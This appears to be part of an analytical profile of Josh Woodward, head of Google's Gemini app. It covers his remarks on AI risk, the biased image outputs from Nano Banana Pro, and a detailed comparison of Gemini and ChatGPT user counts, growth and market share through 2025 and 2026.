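Woodward's best-known comment on the dangers of AI comes from the end of his March 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, when the hosts asked for any other contrarian opinions. He urged founders to think about the values they were building in and whether they wanted to replace people or "amplify human creativity". He said that Silicon Valley sometimes changes things for generations, that "they can change for good or bad", and that founders should consider the consequences. He didn't say which bad changes he had in mind. This was general advice to founders, with AI video as his example, rather than a warning about Google's own agents, and he gave it before he ran the Gemini app.

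CNBC described a tension in Woodward's job between releasing products quickly enough to compete and keeping the public's trust.

Pictures from Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in the app, are an example of what can damage that trust. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that when asked to show a volunteer helping children in Africa, the generator almost always produced a white woman surrounded by Black children, sometimes with the logo of a real charity. Critics called these "white savior" images. Google replied that some prompts can challenge its guardrails and that it was committed to improving them. Google had good reason to test how its new generator depicted race, because the app had made the opposite mistake in 2024 with its Vikings and popes. Google didn't explain in its reply why the stereotype had got through.

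In his main product announcements of 2026, Woodward treated safety as a matter of mistakes and controls. He warned in January that Personal Intelligence would misjudge people and in November that Tasks would sometimes fail, and both times he told users how to correct the errors. These warnings are useful and more candid than many launch posts, but they cover a narrow range of risks. They have little to do with his broader question of whether AI tools will replace people, even though Gemini now makes phone calls that a human assistant might once have made.

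Other people at Google speak for the safety of the models. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. This division of responsibility is reasonable, since Woodward doesn't build the models, but a user whose agent sends the wrong email won't know or care whether the model or the app was at fault.

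## User numbers and the comparison with ChatGPT

When Woodward took over the Gemini app in April 2025, it had about 350 million monthly users. The number passed 1 billion in August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), which calls the app the fastest-growing product in the company's history. ChatGPT is still bigger, but it's hard to say by how much because Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users.

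### Google's figures

| Date | Monthly active users | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million | Google's internal data, shown in court |
| May 2025 | over 400 million | Pichai, at Google I/O |
| July 2025 | over 450 million | Pichai, on the second-quarter results call |
| October 2025 | over 650 million | Pichai, on the third-quarter results call |
| February 2026 | over 750 million | Pichai, on the fourth-quarter results call |
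| May 2026 | over 900 million | Google |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Alphabet, with its second-quarter results |
| 11 August 2026 | over 1 billion | Google, in a blog post |

The March 2025 figure, which Google never announced, came out that April in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, along with counts of daily users. The number of daily users had nearly quadrupled in the five months before Woodward's appointment, from 9 million in October 2024 to 35 million in March 2025, while Hsiao was still in charge.

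None of the monthly totals in the table came from Woodward, who has instead announced numbers about particular features. In September 2025, for instance, he posted that 23 million people had used the app for the first time in the roughly two weeks after it got a new image generator, Nano Banana.

Most of the totals are rounded minimums, so they show the pace of growth only roughly. The app's monthly users grew by about 25 million a month between March and July 2025, more than 60 million a month from July to October, and about 30 million a month from then until February 2026. Growth picked up again in the spring. Alphabet again gave the figure as 1 billion or more when it reported its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this was 54% more than a year earlier.

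### What a monthly count leaves out

In a monthly user count, someone who asks Gemini one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Google has better numbers and publishes them for other products. On the October 2025 results call, Pichai (2025) said that AI Mode in Search had more than 75 million daily users, but he gave only a monthly figure for the Gemini app. Rijo notes that the October 2026 results had no daily figure for the app either.

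The court data is the best public evidence of how much the comparison depends on whether monthly or daily users are counted. In March 2025, about a tenth of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a given day. Google estimated that ChatGPT had 600 million monthly users and 160 million daily users at the time, which means more than a quarter of its monthly users opened it on a given day. ChatGPT had 1.7 times as many monthly users as Gemini and about 4.6 times as many daily users. These ratios may have changed a lot since, but Google hasn't released the numbers needed to check.

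People seem to have begun using the app more heavily. Pichai said that queries tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. Monthly users rose by about 44% between the two quarters' results calls, so the average user was making roughly twice as many queries. Some of that increase probably came from Nano Banana, since people often try several versions of the same picture.

In August 2026, Google said that 63% of users talk to Gemini aloud. That could mean they have long spoken conversations with it, or that they set timers, as they used to do with Google Assistant. Gemini has been replacing Assistant on Android phones, and some Assistant users may have kept their old habits.

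Many Android phones also come with Gemini already installed. A Google executive testified in the antitrust case that the company had been paying Samsung since January 2025 to put it on new phones. An installed app doesn't add to the count until someone uses it, but having it a button press away makes occasional use much more likely. iPhone owners generally have to download the app themselves, and Google reported "100 million+ active users on iOS", about a tenth of the total. Android would have more Gemini users anyway, because it has far more phones worldwide. Still, most of the billion users evidently reach Gemini through Google's own systems or a web browser, rather than by downloading a ChatGPT rival from Apple's store.

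### The comparison in October 2025

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT at its developer conference that October. Pichai announced 650 million monthly users for Gemini at the end of the same month. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give ChatGPT's lead, because OpenAI counted weekly users and Google counted monthly users.

But that is close to the smallest the gap could have been. ChatGPT's monthly total includes its 800 million weekly users and everyone else who used it that month but not that week. If four in five monthly users used it in a typical week, ChatGPT had 1 billion monthly users and the gap was 350 million.

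If 60% of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a typical week, it had 390 million weekly users, less than half of ChatGPT's number. The 80% and 60% are illustrations, since neither company publishes the real proportions. But with any realistic proportions, ChatGPT's lead is larger than 150 million when both products are counted over the same period.

### The comparison in 2026

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million in late February 2026. On 31 July, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users", but CTV News reported that this covered all its products, including Codex, its programming tool. A month later, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT alone had more than 1 billion weekly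 users. By 21 October the figure was 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, monthly users | over 650 million | over 1 billion | about 54% |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | over 800 million | over 1.2 billion | about 50% |

By the companies' own counts, Gemini kept pace with ChatGPT over the year but hardly caught up. The difference between the two raw numbers grew from about 150 million to about 200 million, and it still understates ChatGPT's lead for the same reason as before.

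The one monthly figure for ChatGPT from this period comes from the research firm Sensor Tower, which estimated that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion monthly app users by June (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Google's own figures put Gemini between 900 and 950 million at that point, but its total appears to include people who use Gemini on a computer, while Sensor Tower counted only mobile app users. Adding ChatGPT's web users would widen the gap.

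OpenAI's count may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study that OpenAI researchers co-wrote. According to the footnote, OpenAI identified logged-in users by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser. Someone with a work account and a personal one could count as two users, and so could someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way, or how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents. Google didn't explain in its announcement of a billion users how it counts people with several Google accounts, so its figure may have the same flaw.

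The number of paying customers would better show how much people value each product, but only OpenAI has given one. It told reporters in early December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Faisal warns against comparing this with the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February, because the new total includes business plans and the old one didn't. Alphabet's latest results give neither the number of people paying for Gemini nor the app's revenue.

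### Market share

Outside estimates are much more favorable to Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% over the same period, so ChatGPT's share went from nearly five times Gemini's to less than twice.

Another measurement firm, Comscore, measured the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants. Rijo reports that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't disclose its panel sizes or a margin of error, according to Rijo.

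"Market share" can mean different things in these reports. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) dated the drop to June 2026, though Apptopia already had ChatGPT at 45.3% in January. Estimates based on website visits are especially limited because they miss mobile apps, which account for 83% of AI use worldwide according to Graphite, a search-marketing firm. The widely repeated figure that ChatGPT had ten times Gemini's web traffic in April 2025 therefore covered only a small part of AI use.

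ChatGPT could lose share and still gain users because the whole market was growing, but this doesn't explain why outside estimates show Gemini catching up much faster than the companies' own counts do. Timing explains part of the difference. Between February and July 2026, Gemini's user count rose by about a quarter and ChatGPT's by about a tenth. ChatGPT's jump to 1.2 billion users came after Comscore's data ended.

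Even so, that difference in growth is far too small to explain why the ratio of Gemini's prompts to ChatGPT's more than doubled in Comscore's data. Either Gemini did much better in the United States than elsewhere, or its American users began sending it many more prompts each. The second would be very good news for Woodward, who wants people to rely on the app every day. But Comscore didn't say how many people it was tracking, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

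### Nano Banana

On 26 August 2025, Google released Nano Banana, which could edit photos while keeping the people in them recognizable. Using it to turn oneself into a toy figurine quickly became a craze. People had made 5 billion images with Nano Banana by the end of September, and the Gemini app reached first place in Apple's App Store.

The timing makes Nano Banana the most convincing single cause of the app's growth. In the published figures, the app grew fastest between July and October 2025, when it gained 200 million monthly users. The 23 million new users Woodward reported are only about a ninth of that gain, but they cover just Nano Banana's first two weeks, before the app topped the app store. He didn't say how many of them came for the images or how many were still using the app in October.

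People have kept making images with Gemini, but image-making hasn't grown as fast as the app's user numbers. The earlier figure of five billion images in about five weeks works out to roughly 140 million a day. In August 2026, Google reported more than 150 million a day, when the app had at least 50% more users. If Google counted images the same way both times, the average user now makes fewer of them. This is what you would expect if many people joined for Nano Banana and later users came for other reasons.

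### Gemini 3 and other causes

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose later that month. But Google released an improved image generator, Nano Banana Pro, two days after the model, so download figures can't show which release people wanted. Monthly users also grew more slowly that winter than in the autumn. A better model might still have kept existing users from leaving or led them to ask more questions, but neither effect would show up clearly in a monthly user total.

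The app's growth in the summer of 2026 is stronger evidence that it can gain users without the best model. It went from 900 million users to a billion while Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and DeepMind's troubles were in the news. Most people who want help with an email or a recipe probably neither know nor need to know which company leads at writing code.

Google's distribution helps explain the app's size and why it kept growing through a bad summer for the models. It doesn't explain the sudden acceleration in the autumn of 2025 as well, because Gemini was already on Android phones before then. But Google was also expanding its distribution at the time, which may have contributed to the acceleration. Pichai mentioned "deep integrations with Gemini" in the Chrome browser that quarter.

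The effect of free offers is harder to see. Google hasn't said how many people joined because of them, or how many students stayed after their free year. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026, Google limited free accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had been using. A sharp fall in users afterwards would have suggested that the better free models mattered, but Google made Tasks free five weeks later, which will make any effect harder to isolate.

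Woodward's own contribution is the hardest to isolate. DeepMind built Nano Banana and Gemini 3, other parts of Google control Android and Chrome, and daily use was already rising quickly before he arrived. His team deserves some credit for presenting the new models in a form people enjoyed and for keeping the app growing through a craze that could easily have ended in disappointment. But it is impossible to tell from the user numbers whether another capable manager with the same models and phones would have done worse.

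### How Woodward, his bosses and the press describe the race

Woodward seldom names ChatGPT or OpenAI when he explains what the Gemini app is for. In his January 2026 post about Personal Intelligence, he compared Gemini only with chatbots in general, and called the data Google already holds "a key differentiator". He also didn't mention market position when he promised the "most personal, proactive, and powerful assistant". In CNBC's November 2025 interview, the reporter, rather than Woodward, described his job as partly about moving fast enough to compete.

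Not naming the market leader is sensible marketing for the smaller product, since naming it would remind people that a competitor is ahead. It also fits Woodward's habit at Labs of watching customers more than dashboards. His phrase "most personal" still compares Gemini with other assistants, so leaving them unnamed doesn't mean he is indifferent to the competition.

Pichai has been more direct with his staff. CNBC reported that he told them at a December 2024 meeting that Gemini's consumer growth would be the company's biggest focus in 2025 and that there was work to do to "close the gap". In public he prefers to compete on technology, and he told the I/O audience in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro "sweeps the LMArena leaderboard in all categories" (LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer). He mentioned neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT in that speech or in his remarks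 on the October 2025 results, though he did name Anthropic, another rival, as a customer for Google's chips.

Hassabis usually describes the app as a step towards a universal assistant, which suggests that ChatGPT's lead may be temporary. But he has also criticized OpenAI by name. In January 2026 he told Axios he was surprised that it had moved so early to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and said Google had no plans to do the same in Gemini. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI.

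Reporters' verdicts on the race between Google and OpenAI change with the latest figures. In late 2025, Muppidi described Gemini as "nipping at OpenAI's heels". OpenAI seemed to agree. That December its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Fortune suggested in February that OpenAI's lost market share could complicate its plans to go public. Six months later, reporters were describing Google as the struggling company because of its late models and a change of leadership at DeepMind. Six days after that change, Google announced that Gemini had reached one billion monthly users.
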